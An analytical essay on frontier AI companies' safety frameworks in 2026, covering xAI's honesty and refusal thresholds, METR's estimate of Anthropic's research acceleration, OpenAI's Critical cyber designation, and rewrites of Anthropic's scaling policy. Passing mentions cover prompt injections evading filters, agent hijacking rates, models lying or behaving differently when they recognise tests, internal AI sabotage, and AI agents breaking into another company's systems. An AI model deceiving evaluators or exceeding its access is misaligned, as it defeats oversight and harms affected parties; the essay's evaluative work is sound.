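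The company had dropped the mark by the time it released Grok 4.5. It launched the model on 8 July 2026, eight days after the new framework took effect, using the company name SpaceXAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67 per cent on "MASK-Rectified", a regraded test that no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The correction has merit, because playing a role isn't lying. But xAI didn't publish a score under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 49 per cent reflects a more honest model. The rate also depends on which answers are judged to be obvious role-play, and a more generous judgement lowers it. xAI described the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

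A published score may be wrong even if the test has not changed. xAI admitted in November 2025 that its earlier refusal results covered only English prompts, although it had said the test covered six languages. In August 2026 it corrected the MASK result and several others in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), five days after the card's original date.

### One answer in twenty

The mark for biology and chemistry looks stricter than the one for honesty, but it is harder to check because the questions are internal and none of the cards in the table reports an answer rate on them. The nearest figures are for Grok 4.1's input filter, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests. It missed 3 per cent of restricted biology queries and no chemistry queries. When testers added prompt injections, text meant to trick the filter, it missed 20 per cent of biology queries and 12 per cent of chemistry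 queries. The main model might still have refused those requests, so the figures don't show a breach. But the increase shows that it matters a lot whether the mark applied to plain questions or disguised ones, which xAI never specified.

xAI later reported that Grok 4.5, with all its safeguards on, correctly refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous biology queries and 96.7 per cent of chemistry queries in its internal tests. That implies failure rates of 2.1 and 3.3 per cent, which would have met the old mark had it still applied and had the questions been comparable.

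A rate of 1 in 20 sounds low, but people can try more than once. Suppose that each attempt to get a restricted answer succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chance of the next. Then:

P(at least one success in 14 attempts) = 1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51

P(at least one success in 45 attempts) = 1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90

At Grok 4.5's rate of 2.1 per cent for biology, a persistent person would need 33 attempts for an even chance of success and could make them in an afternoon.

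Independence is only an assumption, though. The 5 per cent is an average over many queries, and very different systems can have the same average. One system might answer any restricted query 5 per cent of the time, as in the calculation. Another might always answer the same 5 per cent of queries and never answer the rest. Asking the second system the same question 14 times would work no better than asking it once.

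People also learn from a refusal and reword the request. A phrasing that works once may work for many other questions, so their odds can improve with each attempt. But the developer may notice a run of refused requests and close the account. Making a weapon also takes many steps, so a single answer is rarely enough. The answer rate in the framework doesn't capture any of these effects, and a developer would need to measure repeated and adapted attempts to know which matters most.

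### Is a weak mark better than none?

xAI uses MASK to judge the risk of losing control of a model. Within about two weeks of the framework's publication, AI Lab Watch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the MASK pass mark was far too lax and, more fundamentally, that the test has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a capable model pursues aims that conflict with those of the people responsible for it.

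The second objection is more serious, because a stricter pass mark wouldn't answer it. A model can fail MASK by being too obedient and lying when its instructions push it to. A model with hidden aims could pass by answering honestly whenever it suspected a test, and xAI acknowledged in the framework that models may behave differently when they recognise one. xAI's explanations of its scores also suggest that MASK partly measures obedience. The company thought that Grok Code Fast 1 might have lied more because it was trained to answer any request that didn't show clear criminal intent, and that Grok 4.20 might have lied less because it followed instructions better. MASK is still somewhat relevant to control, since people who supervise a model rely partly on what it tells them.

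A pass mark also covers only what its test measures. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a model while it uses tools such as email. The attacks succeeded against Grok 4 in 2 per cent of cases and against Grok 4.20 in 33 per cent. If xAI ran the test the same way both times, the model became far easier to hijack while its MASK score improved. No pass mark applied to hijacking.

The best reply to the critics is that outsiders can check a weak public number and press the company to tighten it, which they can't do with a vague promise. Such a check has already been made. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the 50 per cent threshold "comically bad", but still used it to conclude, by comparing two published figures, that xAI had violated its own framework with Grok Code Fast 1. Under the June 2026 text, the same release would comply as long as xAI had determined that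 the risks were acceptable.

There is less support for the hope that a weak mark will be tightened. xAI never lowered the MASK mark or set the additional thresholds it said it planned, and after ten months it removed the marks. The check was possible only because xAI chose to publish the failing score, and it had no visible consequence. AI Lab Watch reported that the company hadn't replied. A lax mark is useful for catching a broken promise, but passing it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

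### Expert judgement instead of a mark

OpenAI relies more on judgement. Its framework defines levels of ability in words, and the company decides whether the evidence shows that a model has reached one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card concluded that the coding model was very capable in cybersecurity but had not reached the High level, which the company expected models to reach soon. In biology, OpenAI treated the model as High and deployed it with the safeguards for that level.

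Judgement lets a company weigh several kinds of evidence together and discount a test that has stopped working. It also lets the company treat a model as dangerous because it might be, without waiting for proof. A company bound by a fixed mark can do none of this. Under xAI's rule, a score of 49 per cent was a pass however uncertain the measurement, and 71.9 per cent was a failure even if the test was poorly suited to a coding model.

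Judgement makes a safety conclusion harder for outsiders to check. Someone who reads that a model falls short of High in cybersecurity can't tell what score would have changed that conclusion, and has to trust people whose employer wants to release the model.

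## What happens when a developer nears a capability threshold?

When a model nears a capability threshold, the evidence is often too mixed to show whether the model has crossed it, but the developer still has to decide what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this in the second half of 2026. Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of its own progress, and OpenAI had to judge whether GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was good enough at hacking to count as Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Each company eventually announced that it had reached its threshold, though on different grounds and with different consequences.

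### What counts as crossing Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic doesn't think its models are close to replacing its research staff, so the dispute is about the other route to its threshold for automated AI research, a doubled rate of progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy attaches four conditions to that route:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", meaning the overall ability of its models.
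- The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest "extended progress" it has observed without such help. Extended means "over at least three model generations".
- It must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
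- It must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

The three-generation rule applies to the baseline. The policy sets no minimum duration for the doubling, although a brief spurt would probably fail the last condition. A plausible case that AI caused the doubling is enough, and "substantially" has no percentage attached. But the total rate of progress has to double, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if a shortage of computing power cancelled out the speedup from AI.

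Once it has crossed the threshold, Anthropic promises to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also promises to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, and systematically assess Claude's behaviour for signs of dangerous tendencies. Its in-house search for jailbreaks must outperform that of its bug bounty participants, and it had already marked this goal as complete in October. Risk reports must cover progress on all this work, and at least one disinterested outside expert must review them. The policy sets no deadline for the research or the logging.

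Nothing on that list requires Anthropic to stop or slow down, and in February the company had removed its general promise to pause. The policy requires Anthropic to delay in only two circumstances. The first is when it has a clear lead over competitors, which is unlikely while OpenAI is releasing models of similar strength. The second is when every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match their precautions before going ahead.

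### The estimates before November

Anthropic's early evidence on this threshold was weak. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

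The August risk report had better data. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR also saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the number was to the threshold. METR wrote that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, and METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models at that date were low.

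Anthropic then published two more estimates in system cards. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, it reported no sustained doubling and a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of about 1.7. These estimates and the 1.97 came from different calculations, so they don't show that progress slowed after July.

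### How METR arrived at 1.9

On 5 November METR published a much more detailed study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

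The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI designed to put many benchmarks on one scale. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 per cent. Epoch's method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

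expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

METR then looked at how fast the ability scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

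speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The estimated ratio was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is close to the policy's idea of two years' progress in one, provided that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. The index is built on that assumption.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that there were three such models, whose training runs finished between July and October. Someone limited to the released models would therefore have got a lower estimate later.

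In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers, with some early signs of more independent work. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

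### Reasons to doubt the 1.9

METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, though most of the alternatives came out around 2. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the gap may exist because earlier figures understated how good Anthropic's models were, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

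Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's threshold refers to aggregate capabilities, and an index built from gradable tasks is a proxy for them.

Another objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument appears in Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. Ord estimates that the pace rose only about 1.4 times once that jump is set aside. A rough check gives a similar answer. Anthropic had earlier fitted a line to eight of its models up to Claude Opus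 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. If METR's rate applies to that line:

progress in a year at 1.9 times the old rate = 1.9 × 13.6 ≈ 25.8 points

progress without the jump = 25.8 − 5.8 = 20.0 points

speed-up without the jump = 20.0 / 13.6 ≈ 1.5

Subtracting all 5.8 points treats them as a one-off. Some of them may be part of the acceleration that METR was trying to measure, in which case this subtracts too much. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair defence of METR, but other readers cannot weigh the unpublished evidence.

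A different baseline could raise or lower the estimated speed-up. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that growth in 2023–25 may have been unusually slow. If so, the current pace could be nearly double METR's baseline but well short of double Anthropic's fastest extended progress without AI, which the policy also requires. But AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers in 2025. If that help raised the baseline, the speed-up relative to progress without AI would be larger than 1.9.

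### Whether 1.9 crosses a line drawn at 2

METR's best estimate is a little below 2, and its interval includes values on both sides. One could also ask how much faster Anthropic is moving because of AI alone. The acceleration is the extra 0.9 above the old rate. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that:

pace due to AI = 1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.72

This is close to the figure in the Haiku 5.5 card only by coincidence, since the card estimated the total speed-up. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the total speed-up would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace, because 80% of the 1.25 increase is 1. METR's interval includes that value too. The table shows how the verdict depends on what the threshold means.

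| Reading of the threshold | Evidence | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| The total pace has doubled, by the best estimate | 1.9 | No, narrowly |
| The total pace has doubled, with 95% confidence | 1.5 to 2.8 | No |
| A doubled pace is ruled out with 95% confidence | 1.5 to 2.8 | It isn't ruled out |
| AI alone has doubled the pace | About 1.7 | No |
| The total pace has doubled, counting all developers' models | 1.4 | No |
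| Anthropic expects a doubling, with AI as a plausible major cause | The company's forecasts | Yes, according to Anthropic |

The last row is closest to the policy's text, because the policy allows expectation as well as observation and does not require AI's own share to reach 2.

Anthropic would have been well past 2 if its threshold had used other measures. In informal Slack polls, staff using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If the code was as good and as concise as before, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled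 a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not by itself meet Anthropic's threshold.

### How Anthropic reached its verdict

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her view fits the policy's wording well. If Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times the old rate, and METR had found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in the next twelve months, it would be odd for the company not to expect to reach 2 times. But METR was not confident that it had found every bottleneck, so this expectation could still prove wrong.

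On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, whose duties include interpreting its scaling policy. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against the policy.

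Anthropic gave its own conclusion sooner, in its share-sale filing. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met because of what it expected of future models, and deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

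Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, two variants of the same underlying model, one day before that last filing (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be right, because the card covers only one model while the filing describes the company's direction.

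The difference between the company meeting the threshold and a model crossing it affects Anthropic's obligations. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and Anthropic must get a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers such a model. If only future models will qualify, a report on today's models might not trigger that duty, even though Anthropic says that the company as a whole has met the threshold. The duty to delay is broader because it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but it still depends on competitors' positions. In the filing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports.

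On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out voluntary measures by the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include the training delay of at least six weeks and a trial waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Staff may still use it for security and safety research once they have checked that it is safe to use internally. The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei wants the law to require about 60 to 90 days, so the trial period is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends. The policy didn't require either measure, and the fact that they came three weeks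 after the announcement doesn't show that the threshold prompted them.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks contains no number. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical if, using tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, in February 2026, as a precaution.

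On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model, starting with selected organisations. Paying ChatGPT users were to get access over the following days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers could use the model's full hacking abilities. The general version refused advanced hacking requests.

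The April 2025 text required OpenAI to have safeguards during development at the Critical level, and to halt development until it had specified which safeguards and security controls would be adequate at that level. OpenAI's August pause was narrower, since work that met the stronger controls could continue. The company also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. But it did so after its agents had broken into another company's systems, so the effect of the threshold is hard to separate from the effect of that incident.

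Whether OpenAI kept its commitment therefore depends on when it had adequate safeguards. If they were ready before the large training run began on 28 August, four days before the designation, the sequence fits the framework. If they weren't, OpenAI kept developing its models after it had reason to think one might be Critical, though before it had made that finding. The public dates don't show which is true, because OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were adequate.

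The release is easier to reconcile with the text, because OpenAI can deploy a Critical model once it has sufficient safeguards. The company restricted Astra's dangerous abilities and released the rest, which kept most of the model's commercial value while responding to the specific risk. This approach works for hacking to the extent that the restrictions hold. It would be much harder with Anthropic's threshold, because the danger there comes from how the company uses its models internally, and refusing requests from the public would do little about that.

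### Precaution or proof

A developer that takes a proof-based reading acts once the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold, while one that takes a precautionary reading acts once it can no longer rule that out. OpenAI took the precautionary reading on 7 August and made a firm finding 25 days later. If it had waited for the finding, staff could have spent those 25 days working on Astra under the weaker controls.

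METR's interval shows how far apart the two readings can be. Its lower end is the best estimate divided by about 1.27 (1.9 / 1.5), and its upper end is the best estimate multiplied by about 1.47 (2.8 / 1.9). Suppose later estimates are equally uncertain:

lowest estimate that proves a doubling = 2 × 1.27 ≈ 2.5

highest estimate that rules out a doubling = 2 / 1.47 ≈ 1.4

For figures between 1.4 and 2.5, whether the threshold counts as crossed depends on who has the burden of proof. All the figures that Anthropic and METR produced from August onwards for Anthropic's own models, from 1.5 to 1.97, fall in this range. A strict precautionary reading would have required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed by September at the latest, while under a strict proof-based reading it would still be waiting for proof.

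Which reading is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the developer has crossed the threshold, L the loss from failing to act when it has, and F the cost of acting when it hasn't. Acting is worthwhile if:

p × L > (1 − p) × F

METR's figures suggest a probability of roughly 40 per cent that the total pace had at least doubled. This estimate is approximate because it treats the upper half of the confidence interval as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a confidence interval isn't strictly a statement of probability. With p = 0.4, acting is worthwhile if L is more than 1.5 times F. L could be far more than 1.5 times F for a threshold meant to give early warning of AI development that people can no longer control.

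Test scores show progress only after the research behind it has taken place, which strengthens the case for precaution. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had recognised an earlier acceleration late. By including the word "expect" in its policy, the company allowed itself to act before the scores confirmed a doubling, but this also makes the result hard for outsiders to check. They can dispute an estimate of 1.9 by examining the models and the method, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much it expects them to speed up its research.

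False alarms can also cause harm. Restricting Astra's hacking abilities also limits people who want to use those abilities to find and fix flaws. If a company declares thresholds crossed too readily, its staff may stop taking the declarations seriously, or its managers may look for reasons to raise the thresholds. A developer can also benefit from announcing that its model is dangerously capable, because customers and investors may pay more attention to the capability than to the danger.

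A precautionary reading is also easier to adopt when it requires little of the developer. OpenAI's announcement in August interrupted work on a model it was about to sell, and its designation in September came with limits on who could use the model's full abilities. Anthropic's announcement in November committed it mainly to security and monitoring work that it had already planned, and did not require a pause. Anthropic probably read its policy correctly, and the announcement gave the public an important warning, but it was a much weaker test of whether the company would keep a promise that required sacrifice.

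## What happens when the threshold or the promise is rewritten?

Anthropic is the best company to study for rewritten thresholds and promises because it has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023 and kept a changelog. Until February 2026, every version included a promise to stop training and deploying models if the safeguards weren't ready, which could have required a sacrifice. Anthropic then removed the promise.

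### From three months to six

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute, from hardware and algorithms combined, grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests also had to leave a sixfold margin below the dangerous level, and the two figures fitted together. Suppose a model passed with exactly the required margin and then grew by the full fourfold before its next test:

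margin left at the next test = 6 / 4 = 1.5

The model would still need one and a half times its new effective compute to become dangerous, so the company should have caught it in time.

In version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval, dropped the sixfold margin, and extended the three-month limit to six months. Staff would now informally forecast how much a model might improve before the next round. A footnote in the May 2025 text made a margin discretionary by letting the responsible scaling officer restrict a model just below a threshold to less than a fourfold increase.

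Anthropic disclosed four lapses when it published version 2.0. Two of them, the late tests and the missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, came up earlier. In the third, staff changed the tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, though its ambiguous wording may have required an update. In the fourth, the tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps more carefully. In the other three cases it changed the policy, lengthening the interval between tests, clarifying the wording and removing the fixed margin. These changes don't show whether Anthropic had learned that its rules were badly drafted or preferred to fit them to its habits.

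Version 2.0 was also stricter in that it required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. Under the policy as it stood by March 2025, if Anthropic couldn't make that case for a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Under that stricter rule, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. But in the two months before the launch, it had revised the policy twice, each time reducing what a company in its position had to have ready.

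The first revision, on 31 March, dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the current one. The company said that thresholds don't come in neat levels and that it would instead review the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It described two more advanced thresholds in words, but left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update and had not settled them when it launched its first ASL-3 model.

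The second revision, on 14 May, changed a footnote about theft of model weights. The ASL-3 Security Standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to every sophisticated or state-compromised insider. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still required controls on other employees.

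Anthropic argued that the weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For the research threshold, it said the main danger was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft. Anthropic may well be right about jailbreaks, but even one employee who stole the weights could publish them, and then anyone could run the model without its classifiers. The new footnote left out the people best placed to do this.

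If Anthropic had failed the standard, the same policy would have required it to find interim measures that gave equal assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and to delete the weights if it couldn't. Anthropic had also promised not to train models of comparable or greater ability until it met the standard. The changelog doesn't show whether Anthropic could have met the older wording, so the narrower footnote may have made the launch possible or made no difference.

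### What version 3.0 removed and added

Another threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched an earlier model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework replaced the threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

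The same version changed what Anthropic had to do about dangerous models in general. The table compares Anthropic's May 2025 text with Anthropic's rewrite.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training comparable or stronger models until security meets the required standard, whatever rivals do | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals can show strong safeguards |
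| Existing models | Withdraw the model or delete its weights if interim measures fall short | No equivalent promise |
| Security against states | ASL-4 security, at minimum, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research | A similar level recommended to the whole industry; Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research |
| Planned safeguards | Conditions for training or deployment | Partly dated public goals that Anthropic grades; missing one blocks nothing |
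| Reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards at set points | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The recommended security level is SL4, the fourth of five levels in a scheme by the research organisation RAND. It is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic dropped some of its firm promises on safeguards, but it still commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections against ordinary chemical and biological weapons, regardless of what competitors do.

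The promise to pause became more explicit before Anthropic dropped it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. By May 2025 the text read "we will pause training". GovAI traces the commitment through every version of the policy before 3.0.

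Under rules added in version 3.0, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on those rival models, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, as well as from the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. These rules don't stop Anthropic from using competition as an excuse, but they make it harder to do so quietly.

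### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, of 2 April, redefined the acceleration threshold and added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy didn't require a delay. That indicates the company's intentions, but readers can't enforce it. On its website, Anthropic described the revision as two minor updates that didn't significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

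Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

In July, version 3.4 narrowed the acceleration threshold so that AI's contribution would not count if the overall pace of progress stayed flat. Anthropic also stopped promising to show fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees would see them, and the rest would get versions with minimal redactions, but the company promised to disclose every redaction in the public version. Anthropic justified the smaller audience by citing the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth. Those reasons are reasonable, but the change means that fewer employees can notice if a published report leaves out something important.

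The graded goals have had some early success. By April Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic graded its jailbreak goal by comparing an automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September. On 19 October it added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Missing a date would be embarrassing, which gives staff a reason to do the work, but it wouldn't delay a model.

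### How other developers allow for careless rivals

OpenAI had written an exception for competition ten months before version 3.0. Its April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only on these conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
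- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The two policies differ mainly in what happens when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic's lead obliges it to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Developers rarely have good information about each other's unreleased models, and that uncertainty keeps OpenAI's requirements in place but lets Anthropic continue.

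OpenAI's conditions have weaknesses too. The company itself decides whether it has met them. Once a dangerous model is on the market, it is easy to argue that one more adds little risk, but if several developers reason this way, the total risk could rise a lot. If each developer only kept its safeguards slightly better than its rival's, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. Still, because OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment, outsiders would have a specific decision to criticise.

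Google DeepMind made a change closer to Anthropic's, but a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same. In September 2025 it widened the framework to cover harmful manipulation, so not all of its revisions have loosened its commitments.

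Meta's first framework, from February 2025, already had something similar to an exception in its definitions, so Meta didn't need to add one. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute have also found weakened commitments across the industry.

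### The argument for rewriting

The case for version 3.0 has three premises:

1. The early thresholds and safeguards were guesses, made before anyone knew how to measure the risks.
2. If a careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be less safe.
3. The policy always allowed revision, so Anthropic was entitled to change it.

If all three are true, Anthropic was right to drop the unconditional promise and say openly what it would do instead.

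There is good evidence that the early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic could not justify the sixfold margin, and by 2026 it could barely tell whether its models had reached the level of a junior researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi criticizes the change, but he says one of the old policy's failures was that it never produced agreement about how much risk the models posed, especially in biology.

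Uncertainty about a threshold is a reason to revise the threshold, but it doesn't determine what a company should do once a model crosses it. Anthropic could have replaced the number and kept the promise to pause. Version 3.0 didn't remove the uncertainty either. Anthropic rewrote its new acceleration threshold within six weeks and again in July, and the changelog describes it as difficult to define in practice.

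The argument about careless rivals depends on how likely a pause is to change who leads. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent if Anthropic goes ahead without a pause, 1 per cent if it pauses and keeps its lead, and 4 per cent if it pauses and a careless rival takes over. These figures are invented for illustration. If q is the probability that a pause hands over the lead:

risk with a pause = (1 − q) × 1% + q × 4% = 1% + q × 3%

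A pause is safer when this is below 2 per cent, that is, when q is less than one third. A pause of a few weeks is much less likely to make a company lose its lead than one of two years. The premise is therefore a strong reason to avoid long unilateral pauses but a weak reason to avoid short ones. The old promise had no time limit, so a company with an unsolved security problem could have had to stay paused for years. Anthropic could have dealt with that by adding a time limit or an exception like OpenAI's.

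Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that a situation in which it paused and others raced ahead had "not yet arisen". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nine months later, the company did slow down on its own. It delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This suggests that investors didn't expect the pause to ruin the company, although a single day's share price is weak evidence.

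Amodei still considers a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. As he would point out, a company can slow down without having promised to, and the November measures are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay. But without a promise, the company can end a pause whenever it wants, and outsiders can't accuse it of breaking its word if it never pauses.

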